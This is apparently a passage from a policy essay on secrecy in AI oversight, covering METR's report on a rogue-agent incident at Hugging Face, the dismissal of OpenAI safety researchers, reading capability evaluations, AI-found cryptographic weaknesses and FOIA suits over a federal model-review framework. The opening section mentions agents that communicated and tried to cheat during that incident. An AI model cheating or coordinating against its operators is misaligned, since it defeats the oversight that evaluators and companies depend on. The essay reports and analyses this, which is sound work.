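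METR's public report omits material from the private version it gave OpenAI, and most of the cuts that METR explains protected intellectual property. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public report, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name. It is not obvious that any of these cuts kept a dangerous technique from criminals, and the public report still explains in some detail how the agents communicated and tried to cheat.

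METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from cuts the report mentions. This assurance is useful because METR had seen the material and could have refused to make the statement. METR also stands by its findings. But it says in a footnote that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but it means readers are relying on an investigator that has to consider whether the company will invite it back.

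OpenAI also deserves credit for being more helpful than most companies would be about an embarrassing incident still under investigation. METR's first visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI extended access twice after METR pointed out gaps in the data, and eventually shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. Even so, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists things that OpenAI had not disclosed. By comparison, American aircraft accident investigators have a legal right to the wreckage and flight recorders, so they need not worry that an airline won't invite them next time. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation.

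### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

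The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An outsider can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers sent and the policy they are said to have broken. Both sides could be partly right. A company needs rules about what its staff share, even with an evaluator it has invited in, and someone who dislikes an employee's candour can use those rules as a pretext. Whatever OpenAI's motives were, its employees now have reason to be more careful about what they tell METR. An evaluator with six days on the premises depends on staff to mention problems it didn't know to ask about.

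SB 53 would probably not reassure those employees much. It protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a grave danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but not if they report it to a private evaluator like METR.

### Inferring danger from a result

A voter who sees only a headline result can infer more from an alarming one than from a reassuring one. Breaking into a hardened network shows that a model can do so under at least some conditions, but a failure may be due to the tester giving it too little time or poor tools. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different prompting, and AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling".

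An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and then reads that testers found nothing. Assume the test never raises a false alarm. What the legislator should now believe depends on how often the test would catch a dangerous model:

| Chance that the test catches a dangerous model | Chance that the model is dangerous after a clean result |
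|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 26% |

A system card's report that tests found no dangerous capabilities could be very reassuring or nearly worthless, and readers can't tell which unless they know how the tests were done. A company that wants people to trust such a result therefore has more reason to reveal its methods than a company reporting a danger.

Alarming results can also mislead if the test was easier than it sounds. If AISI had not mentioned the router, readers would have concluded that the models could get in from outside, which the test did not show. The number of runs also matters, because a single success would have shown only that the attack was possible. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. A model with a 75% success rate would do that only about 3% of the time, so Astra's true success rate under those conditions is probably higher than 75%.

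Test scores are hard to interpret when readers can't see the tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 14%, 15% and 17%, doing slightly better on the challenges labeled harder. Perhaps the labels describe difficulty for people, or there were few tasks in each group. Either way, legislators shouldn't read much into the word "hard". The comparison between the two models is more reliable because both were tested on the same suite, and it agrees with AISI's finding that the Astra model was much better.

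Partial scores can also warn the public that the next model might succeed where earlier ones failed. When Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an earlier AISI network, in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI published how far each model got. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished, but it completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, which a list of passes and failures would not have shown.

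## Handling a dangerous discovery in cryptography

A mathematical discovery is harder to keep secret than an evaluator's test task, because someone else can make the same discovery independently, however well it is guarded. The US government faced this problem in 2026, when AI companies privately reported weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day. The government had tried to restrict cryptography research before, and enough time has passed to judge how well that worked.

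### Earlier attempts at restriction

Until the 1970s governments did most of the serious research on codes. When universities and private inventors took it up, the NSA tried to restrict some of their work. In 1978 the patent office, on the agency's advice, imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the orders made it a crime for the inventors to discuss their work. Davida and Nicolai complained publicly, and the government lifted the orders within months. Such orders could stop only people who applied for patents, so a mathematician with a new idea could still publish it.

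The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a panel convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which the author could refuse. Davida sat on the panel and dissented. The terms were public, so researchers knew what the agency was asking of them, but the arrangement couldn't stop someone who was determined to release a paper. In 1989 Xerox withheld a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, and the activist John Gilmore posted a copy online.

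Secrecy lasted longer when only a few people knew there was anything to find. In 1974, IBM researchers designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that the US government adopted in 1977, discovered a method now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences pass through the cipher, which can reveal the key. The NSA already knew the method, and IBM agreed to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990, about 16 years after IBM found it.

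IBM had built DES to resist the attack, so its users were safe throughout. But other designers didn't know they had to defend against it, and the Japanese cipher FEAL, published in 1987, turned out to be very weak against it. The secrecy also caused distrust. IBM could not explain why it had chosen certain tables inside DES, and critics suspected for years that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. The tables had in fact made the cipher stronger. The critics had some reason to be suspicious, though, because the NSA had also pressed for a shorter key, which did weaken DES.

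A sixteen-year gap between secret discovery and public rediscovery is not typical either. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, secretly invented the system now called RSA in 1973, and three academics published their own version in 1977.

In the 1990s the government relied on export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that the Constitution protects source code as speech, and an appeals court panel agreed in 1999 by two votes to one. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 before any rehearing took place. Bernstein had largely got what he wanted, but his case left no binding precedent on whether officials may require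 a licence to publish code.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

The NSA created a different kind of mystery when it helped write a standard for elliptic-curve cryptography. This method lets two computers agree on a secret key, or lets one sign a message. A user multiplies a known point on a curve by a secret number and publishes the result. The method is secure as long as nobody can work backwards from the published point to the secret number.

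A US standard adopted in 2000 recommended particular curves, several of which came from "seeds" that the NSA supplied without explanation. A seed is a long number that a designer feeds through a scrambling function to produce a curve. The scrambling prevents the designer from choosing a curve directly, but the designer can still try one seed after another. If one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, the agency could have found a weak curve in about a million tries, which is easy for a computer.

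Many cryptographers thought this unlikely. They became less sure in 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the agency had planted a backdoor in a random number generator from another standard. An NSA employee reportedly remembered that the seeds came from a joke phrase, and volunteers tried to guess it. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer.

On 16 October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had worked out where the seeds came from in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda reproduced the result. This origin makes a backdoor much less plausible, because a designer who starts from the clock has far fewer seeds to choose from than one who can pick any value.

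The explanation would have helped no attacker in 2000, and giving it could have spared the agency a quarter of a century of suspicion. Perhaps nobody there had kept a record. But even an honestly chosen curve can have a weakness its designers missed, and within two months people were worrying about these curves for that reason.

### From private reports to a public warning

Talks between the Trump administration and the companies had begun in the summer. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

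*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that all three companies paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had been on hold since October and that Google's work nearly stopped in November. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times story that the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with it.

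On 30 November, before the public had heard of any discovery, The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to pause their use of the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes his warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". On the same day, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind most of the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack it described would need an impossibly large quantum computer and threatened nothing in use, but many people naturally assumed it was the reason for the pause.

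The NSA issued its warning on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. It told operators of national security systems, which handle the government's most sensitive information, to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. In a press release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, and it described "a significant threat". The same day, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA, and CISA jointly announced that the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat".

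Both statements can be true, because a weakness that nobody can exploit this year may be serious in three years, but releasing them together confused people. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but wanted businesses to switch quickly.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cleared up some of the confusion on 3 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work. The NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. His confirmation carries some weight because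 the NCSC has its own cryptographers, but he did not explain how they had checked the result and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

In their statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the weaknesses they had reported were the ones in the NSA's warning. They said they had worked out the content and timing of the disclosures with the government, and had stressed "the need to move responsibly and quickly". That phrase may be a hint that the companies wanted to speak sooner.

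### What outsiders could work out

After these announcements, the public record looked like this:

| Subject | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Affected systems | Some cryptography now in use | The algorithms |
| Attack | It uses weaknesses in the mathematics that have always existed | The method, its cost, and whether it needs a quantum computer |
| Discovery | Two companies made it separately "in recent months" | The dates |
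| Replacement | The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards | How thoroughly anyone has tested the standards with the same models |
| Limits on research | Both companies restricted access and added safeguards to their models | The text of any NSA request or proposed rule |

Experts started guessing the algorithms within hours. The NSA told operators to check for several methods, including elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit curves, such as the widely used P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The security developer Matthew Garrett was more cautious, pointing out in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm missing from its list isn't necessarily insecure.

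People who seemed to know more gave conflicting hints. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, the usual form of RSA. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusted that the elliptic curve P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

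His warning matters a great deal. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps, which would take a hypothetical machine doing 10^18 steps a second about 11 trillion years. If a new attack took only 2^100 steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the same machine would still need 40,000 years. At 2^80 steps, it would need two weeks. The officials' assurance that there was no immediate threat fits the 2^100 case much better than the 2^80 case, but outsiders cannot tell how close the real figure is to either, or how fast it is falling.

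Investors sold Bitcoin without waiting for more details. Bitcoin relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve to prove who owns each coin, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that Bitcoin's price had fallen to a two-year low by 3 December. A more exact announcement might have caused a smaller or larger fall, depending on what it contained. The fall therefore doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake, although some owners of safe systems probably also panicked.

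Withholding the method was clearly right, but the case for withholding the algorithms' names is much weaker. Naming them officially would have helped attackers by confirming where to look, but elliptic curves and RSA were already the obvious places, and the NSA had to hint at the answer to give useful advice. Without the names, a hospital with one system that uses RSA and another that uses P-256 could not tell which to replace first. NIST (2026), which sets the civilian standards, did little to help. It said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research "reported by Anthropic", which seems to mean the published lattice work. It also urged organisations to switch aggressively, but did not say which of the older algorithms to replace first.

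### The pause and the proposed rules

*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency was disputing stories that it had asked companies to pause code-breaking research. The NSA could deny slowing AI and still have asked three companies to stop one kind of research, but denying the request itself would contradict the sources of The New York Times, Reuters and VandeHei. Those sources may overlap, and VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied. But OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast released on 6 December that the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when", which suggests that officials had made some request.

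Officials had a reasonable motive for a pause. VandeHei reported that some feared China would steal the companies' work and use it to break codes, and China could not steal results that researchers had not yet produced. It seems sensible to halt work briefly while a company secures its computers or officials work out how serious a finding is.

A long one is harder to defend. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) the day before the companies' joint statement. She welcomed careful disclosure, particularly when engineers need time to assess a discovery and protect systems against it, but opposed slowing research. She argued that people trust modern cryptography because experts have spent decades attacking it openly, and that neither national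 borders nor a few laboratories can contain mathematical discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in the field, but her argument does not depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her approvingly, even though both had reportedly paused the research she wanted to continue.

The pause may also have stopped companies from testing the replacements. Chen's list of subjects to avoid included lattice problems as well as the mathematics behind RSA and elliptic curves. Governments are telling everyone to move quickly to standards based mostly on lattices, and one reason to trust those standards is that the strongest AI models have attacked them without much success. Valsorda found Anthropic's lattice paper reassuring because it suggested that the companies were looking for attacks and that this was the best one they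 had found. If they stop looking, that evidence will gradually go out of date. A narrower pause could have exempted research on the new standards, as long as researchers reported any serious weakness privately.

Reuters' sources said the NSA had shown companies proposed rules that went much further than a pause. Under the proposals, people in the AI industry would need American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any significant finding first. The proposals would also limit commercial users' use of AI to find weaknesses in cryptography. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

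The rules would heavily burden foreign staff, who might lose access to their own results, much as Davida nearly did in 1978. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that leading companies and independent experts thought such controls would damage national security. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the plan would fail because foreign companies would do the work instead. He is probably right about the long run, but a few months' delay in another country could still be valuable if defenders use the time.

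The proposed rules also contain nothing that would help anyone break a code. The 1981 panel published its terms, so researchers could argue with them. In 2026, two unnamed people told outsiders about stricter proposals that the companies had already seen. A public draft could have disclosed that the NSA wanted to see cryptographic findings first, without describing any of them. Academic cryptographers could then have objected to a poor definition of "significant", as security researchers did to the definition of intrusion software in 2015.

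### Rediscovery, migration and the head start

As in the earlier exposure calculation, how long to withhold a method depends on how soon others are likely to find it and how long the repair takes. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, and Google was making progress too. This pace of rediscovery looks much closer to Cocks's four years than IBM's sixteen, and is probably faster than either. The three companies may have had similar models and ideas, and a rival with less computing power could take longer. But one of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, and everyone now knows there is something to find. Attacks on cryptography also tend to improve once researchers know where to look.

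The dates of discovery would be the best evidence on this point. Users would have more reason to hurry if the two companies had made their discoveries within the same fortnight than if one had been six months ahead. Publishing the month of each discovery would probably not help an attacker much, though it would show how long the government had known before it warned anyone.

Migration will take longer than 90 days for almost everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years, but now expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, with the critical ones done earlier. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that operators of national security systems already faced a deadline of 1 January. The NCSC kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, and Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional. He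 also said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic and that most people would get it through automatic updates. But computers also use signatures to prove their identity, and Valsorda thought that replacing those had become urgent too.

So someone hostile may well rediscover the method before many organisations have finished switching. Keeping it secret is still worthwhile, because a delay of even six months would let the largest services finish first. Secrecy also matters after the switch. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later, and no update can protect messages already recorded. A way to break an old cipher therefore remains useful for as long as the old messages matter, unlike a software flaw that has been patched.

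The same fact makes a late warning harmful. If a company would have switched its key exchange in September after a warning in August, an adversary may have stored every confidential message the company sent between September and its actual switch. The government needed some time to check the discoveries and prepare its advice, but it could have given a general warning much earlier, since moving to post-quantum cryptography was already official policy and Trump had signed an order in June to speed it up. Telling companies to finish by next summer rather than in several years would have revealed very little of the mathematics.

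Some organisations knew before the public warning. The AI companies knew about their own discoveries, Cloudflare had received a briefing, and Britain had learned through intelligence channels. Eight companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, issued a statement supporting the government on the day of the warning, so they presumably had some notice. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reports that they wanted the move to happen as soon as possible. Telling such companies early makes sense, because they can protect hundreds of millions of people with updates that few will notice. Leaving out independent cryptographers is harder to justify, since they could have checked the findings and then calmed or alarmed the public with some authority. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understood that those who had been told were bound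 to secrecy, and wanted the government to let them talk and to have NIST speak publicly on its behalf.

Soghoian prefers NIST partly because he distrusts the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them. For him, a central question is whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that it did, because the agency dropped P-256 from its recommended list in 2015. This is speculation, since the NSA had until then approved P-256 for secret information and the stronger P-384 for top secret, and may simply have wanted one standard for both. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new also counts slightly against the theory, though an agency that had used such a weakness for a decade might not have told its British partner, and neither would have admitted it to journalists. Given the history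 of the DES tables and the curve seeds, outsiders can reasonably expect the innocent explanation to be right more often than not, but the random number generator shows why they cannot rely on it.

Bitcoin's users were among those who most needed an early warning, because no company can send them all an update. The people who run the network must first agree on a new kind of signature, and then each owner must move their coins to it. Someone who had learned of the discovery in October could have sold before the price fell, but ordinary owners heard about it on the same day as the rest of the market.

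## How courts, Congress and records requests test official secrecy

An outsider who thinks officials are keeping too much secret can request their records and sue if officials refuse. Members of Congress can demand the same records and sometimes hear classified briefings. People have tried both routes to get the framework for reviewing frontier models, but neither had made the framework's text public by early November 2026.

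### How a records request works

Anyone filing a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request can do so without giving a reason, and the agency normally has 20 working days to decide what it will release. Someone who mainly works to inform the public can ask the agency to handle an urgent request ahead of others, and the agency must decide whether to do so within 10 calendar days. FOIA covers agencies but not the president's closest advisers, so whether it covers a document can depend on which office keeps it.

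Agencies often miss these deadlines. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, people submitted a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year, and even simple requests to the Department of Education took 171 days on average. A lawsuit can speed up the process. In another case, Democracy Docket's *Minute order* (2026) records that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had found no relevant records by May. By July it had found 11,103 potentially relevant pages, according to a later order posted by Democracy Docket. The judge required the agency to process 1,000 pages a month, so processing them all could still take most of a year.

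An agency that withholds a record under FOIA must identify which of the law's nine exemptions applies, and since 2016 it must usually also foresee actual harm from disclosure. If the requester sues, a judge reviews the decision afresh. Judges usually read the exemptions narrowly and require the agency to justify what it withholds, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in a case about Justice Department records.

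A requester is at a disadvantage in arguing about a document that only the agency has read. In *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a law professor wanted government reports on personnel management, and an appeals court decided that the agency should list what it was withholding and connect each part to an exemption. Such a list, called a Vaughn index, typically gives each record's date, type and length, with a sentence or two on why the agency withheld it.

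### The Protect Democracy suit

On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy sent its requests to BIS, the Treasury, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asks for the review framework's text, the terms for companies joining the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse, and records showing which companies are involved in each scheme and its legal authority.

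Ten days later ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. ONCD's *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) mentions one full-time contract specialist for such requests, so the shortage may have been real. OSTP replied that the request had to be submitted another way, and BIS and the Treasury did not answer in time, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The group sued on 1 September, three days before the ordinary deadline for most of the agencies, because FOIA lets a requester immediately challenge a refusal to expedite a request.

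Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asked the judge to order the agencies to produce the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. It conceded that such orders are uncommon but cited earlier ones, including one about the legal case for warrantless wiretapping, issued while Congress was holding hearings on the subject. These orders set a deadline for an agency's response but do not decide whether it can refuse to release the records.

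On 15 September the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of legal authority. It dropped its broader requests for the names of participating companies.

The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) reported the same day, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, that the government had released 132 pages with nearly all the text greyed out. He learned little except that Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

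On 30 October ONCD wrote on behalf of all four agencies that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding them all. The two page counts probably describe different sets of records. The file Marcus linked to is labelled as OSTP's first production, and OSTP had released it by the day the request was narrowed, while the 60 pages are those the government found for the four remaining categories.

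The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused despite an agreement in September. The government may still have kept that agreement. Protect Democracy's lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, had said she expected to agree on a production schedule, and an agency can meet a schedule by sending an index of the records it is withholding.

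### Whether the exemptions fit

Bot Mutiny's summary of the index shows which exemptions the government claimed for each kind of record:

| Exemption | What it protects | Framework, 31 July (7 pages) | Draft executive order, 24 May (7 pages) | Messages naming trusted partners (46 pages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | Claimed | | Claimed |
| 3 | Information that another statute protects | Claimed | | Claimed |
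| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information from outside the government | | | Claimed |
| 5 | Privileged government communications, such as legal advice | Claimed | Claimed | |

The claim under Exemption 1 is the hardest to reconcile with what officials said before. ONCD warns in its letter of "grave damage to national security", but in August a White House official defended withholding the framework while treating it as unclassified. An anonymous remark to a reporter doesn't bind the government, and the official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the document later. The executive order that has governed classification since 2009 allows this even after a FOIA request arrives, provided a senior official directs it. A judge could ask who directed it and when.

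Perhaps only some paragraphs are classified, such as any that discuss the NSA's threshold. The same order normally requires officials to mark which portions of a document are classified and which are not. Exemption 1 doesn't protect the unclassified portions, so the government could withhold all seven pages only if another exemption covered those portions.

The warning's wording is also odd. The order has three levels of classification, for information whose disclosure could cause "damage", "serious damage" or "exceptionally grave damage". ONCD's phrase matches none of them exactly but is closest to the last, the test for top secret material. Officials may show top secret papers only to people with the right clearance, in secure conditions. Axios' account of the August briefing mentions a ban on scanning or photographing the framework, a much weaker precaution. All but one of the records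 naming partners are emails to AI companies. Officials may not send classified information by ordinary email, so the names were probably unclassified at the time, unless the companies received the emails on a secure government system.

The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a server that sends out malware, when companies share them with the government. A procedure that officials wrote for reviewing models doesn't seem to fit either category, and neither does a list of customers. The exemption might cover a passage in the framework that describes a particular company's defences.

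Exemption 5 fits the draft executive order well, because the draft includes discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The exemption fits the framework poorly. It protects officials' deliberations before a decision, but the Supreme Court held in 1975 that it doesn't protect an agency's final policy in the same way, and officials had described the framework as finished. In 2001 the court also refused to treat outsiders pursuing their own interests as part of the government, and three AI companies had edited a draft of the framework.

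The government also invoked the presidential communications privilege, which can protect a final document. In 2021 an appeals court ruled against Protect Democracy in an earlier case over this privilege, holding that the government need not release even separable parts of a privileged memo. That memo recorded a conversation with the president, whereas the framework tells companies how to work with officials. A 2013 case may be a closer precedent. It concerned an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely. A federal judge ordered the directive's release and criticised the government for claiming a right to govern by secret law.

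The government's best claim is probably under Exemption 4. It says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, and businesses commonly keep such lists secret. But when officials decide which customers may use a model, the resulting list also records a government decision. Anthropic had published the names of about a dozen Mythos partners in April, so at least those names were no longer confidential.

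The index lists messages clearing partners from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving customers for weeks before the framework was finished and continued afterwards. The only record the government cites for its legal authority is an order Trump had not yet signed. There may be no other legal opinion, or the search may have missed one. The index lists no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms, although the group had specifically asked for them.

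By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these claims.

### Who said they needed the text

Protect Democracy supported its motion with sworn statements from people who wanted to see the framework soon. One came from Josh Becker, a California state senator. California's bill SB 813 would create a commission and let the state designate private organisations to check AI systems, with developers free to decline. In *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker*, Becker (2026) wrote that legislators could not decide whether to follow the federal framework, add to it or depart from it, because none of them could read it. They also feared that federal officials would claim to override state law.

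He contrasted this with his legislature's work on voluntary standards. The legislature had published every version of SB 813, and when consumer advocates objected to a liability provision, legislators removed it in public.

Becker's deadline was less convincing. He signed his statement on 30 August and Protect Democracy filed it on 1 September, but California's legislators had to pass most of the year's bills by 31 August, so the framework would have come too late to affect those votes. He also wanted it to help put any new law into practice, which remained a good reason.

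Hendrix (2026), who edits the non-profit publication Tech Policy Press, wrote in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* that his reporters could not check officials' statements against the text. They had to depend on people who were expected to keep it confidential. He wanted to investigate whether officials had favoured insiders or benefactors, but said he was not claiming they had.

Several of the other witnesses were in business. Tom Chavez (2026), who had built data companies under European and American privacy laws, argues in *Declaration of Tom Chavez* that strict rules can create companies as long as the rules are public, because entrepreneurs can sell help in complying with them. His comparison of the secrecy to "Soviet-era methods" seems excessive for a seven-page voluntary framework. Griff Bohm, who invests in firms that test AI systems, said those firms had no federal specification to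 build to. Rothrock (2026), in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, says his company, Legion LegalTech, a customer that had already sued over the June shutdown, could not find out whether its competitors were among the roughly 100 approved organisations.

No independent evaluator signed a statement, but Protect Democracy's lawyers argued on their behalf that they could not tell whether the government's review covered the kind of behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in. The question is reasonable, but it is the request most likely to involve a real technical secret, because a detailed answer could reveal what the NSA tests for.

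### Why judges usually defer

Judges rarely overrule officials who say that disclosure would harm national security. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that FOIA did not let judges question an official's decision to classify a record. Congress changed the law the next year, over President Ford's veto, so that judges could read classified records privately and check whether officials had classified them properly. Even so, courts generally accept officials' sworn explanations if they are plausible.

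Sagar argued that judges defer to agencies partly because they know too little to predict the harm from releasing a record. A detail that looks harmless may reveal something sensitive to someone who already has related information. A mistaken release also can't be undone, whereas a mistaken decision to withhold a record can be overruled later.

These are good reasons for judges to defer to officials about the NSA's test tasks, but much weaker reasons to defer about the framework's procedural passages. The argument that a document could help an adversary complete a picture is particularly hard to limit, because officials could make it about almost any document. A judge could read the whole framework in 15 minutes and ask the government to explain what an adversary would gain from each paragraph.

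Courts have sometimes ordered disclosure. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York ordered the government to release much of the legal reasoning behind the drone killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen, in Yemen. Officials had defended the killing publicly in similar terms, so the court thought the government could no longer keep that reasoning secret. The court let the government withhold operational details.

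That case took about two and a half years from The New York Times' lawsuit to the memo's release. At the same pace, Protect Democracy would get the framework in early 2029. Judges have even less opportunity to examine export controls, which Congress has exempted from most ordinary review.

### What members of Congress may repeat

Under an explicit provision of FOIA, agencies can't use the Act's exemptions to withhold information from Congress. Members don't need security clearances, but their aides do. Agencies often give committees sensitive information in closed briefings, and members may not repeat the classified parts.

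The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. But colleagues can punish a member who discloses secrets, and agencies may become less willing to share secrets with Congress. The intelligence committees can also vote to publish classified information, and if the president objects, the full chamber can decide. The House committee used this power in 2018 to release a Republican memo about the surveillance of a former Trump adviser, but Trump supported the release.

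Secret information may not help a member of Congress much if the member cannot discuss it publicly. From 2011, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act in a way that would anger Americans. They could not say what the interpretation was, so they could not start a proper public debate about it. Two years later, Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the government was using the law to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk.

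Remarks about secret technical matters are hard to verify. At a hearing in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a remark about Mythos and classified systems that some experts doubted. Outside experts can judge whether a model could plausibly break into a given kind of network, but they cannot examine the network's records. A senator who has heard about an incident in a closed briefing cannot produce the evidence, and if he has misunderstood the briefing, officials may be unable to correct him without revealing something classified. Listeners should therefore give some weight to a well-placed senator's warning without treating it as a test result.

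### What the new Congress could demand

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. Committees they lead will then be able to subpoena the framework, the legal advice behind it and the messages naming trusted partners.

The administration could resist by claiming that some of these are privileged communications with the president, and such disputes are slow. A House committee subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, in April 2019 and did not question him until June 2021. Committees may get some records faster from the companies, which cannot claim the president's privilege themselves. The companies should have their own copies of the messages clearing their customers, but they would be a poor source for the framework's text if officials did stop them from copying it.

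Lawmakers could also press for disclosure by withholding decisions that the administration needs from them. The Senate must confirm the next national cyber director, and senators could refuse to vote until they have seen the framework. Congress has been renewing the legal protections behind GOLD EAGLE for short periods. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. Congress could make a longer renewal conditional on publication of the clearinghouse's terms, though Trump would have to sign the bill or Congress override his veto.

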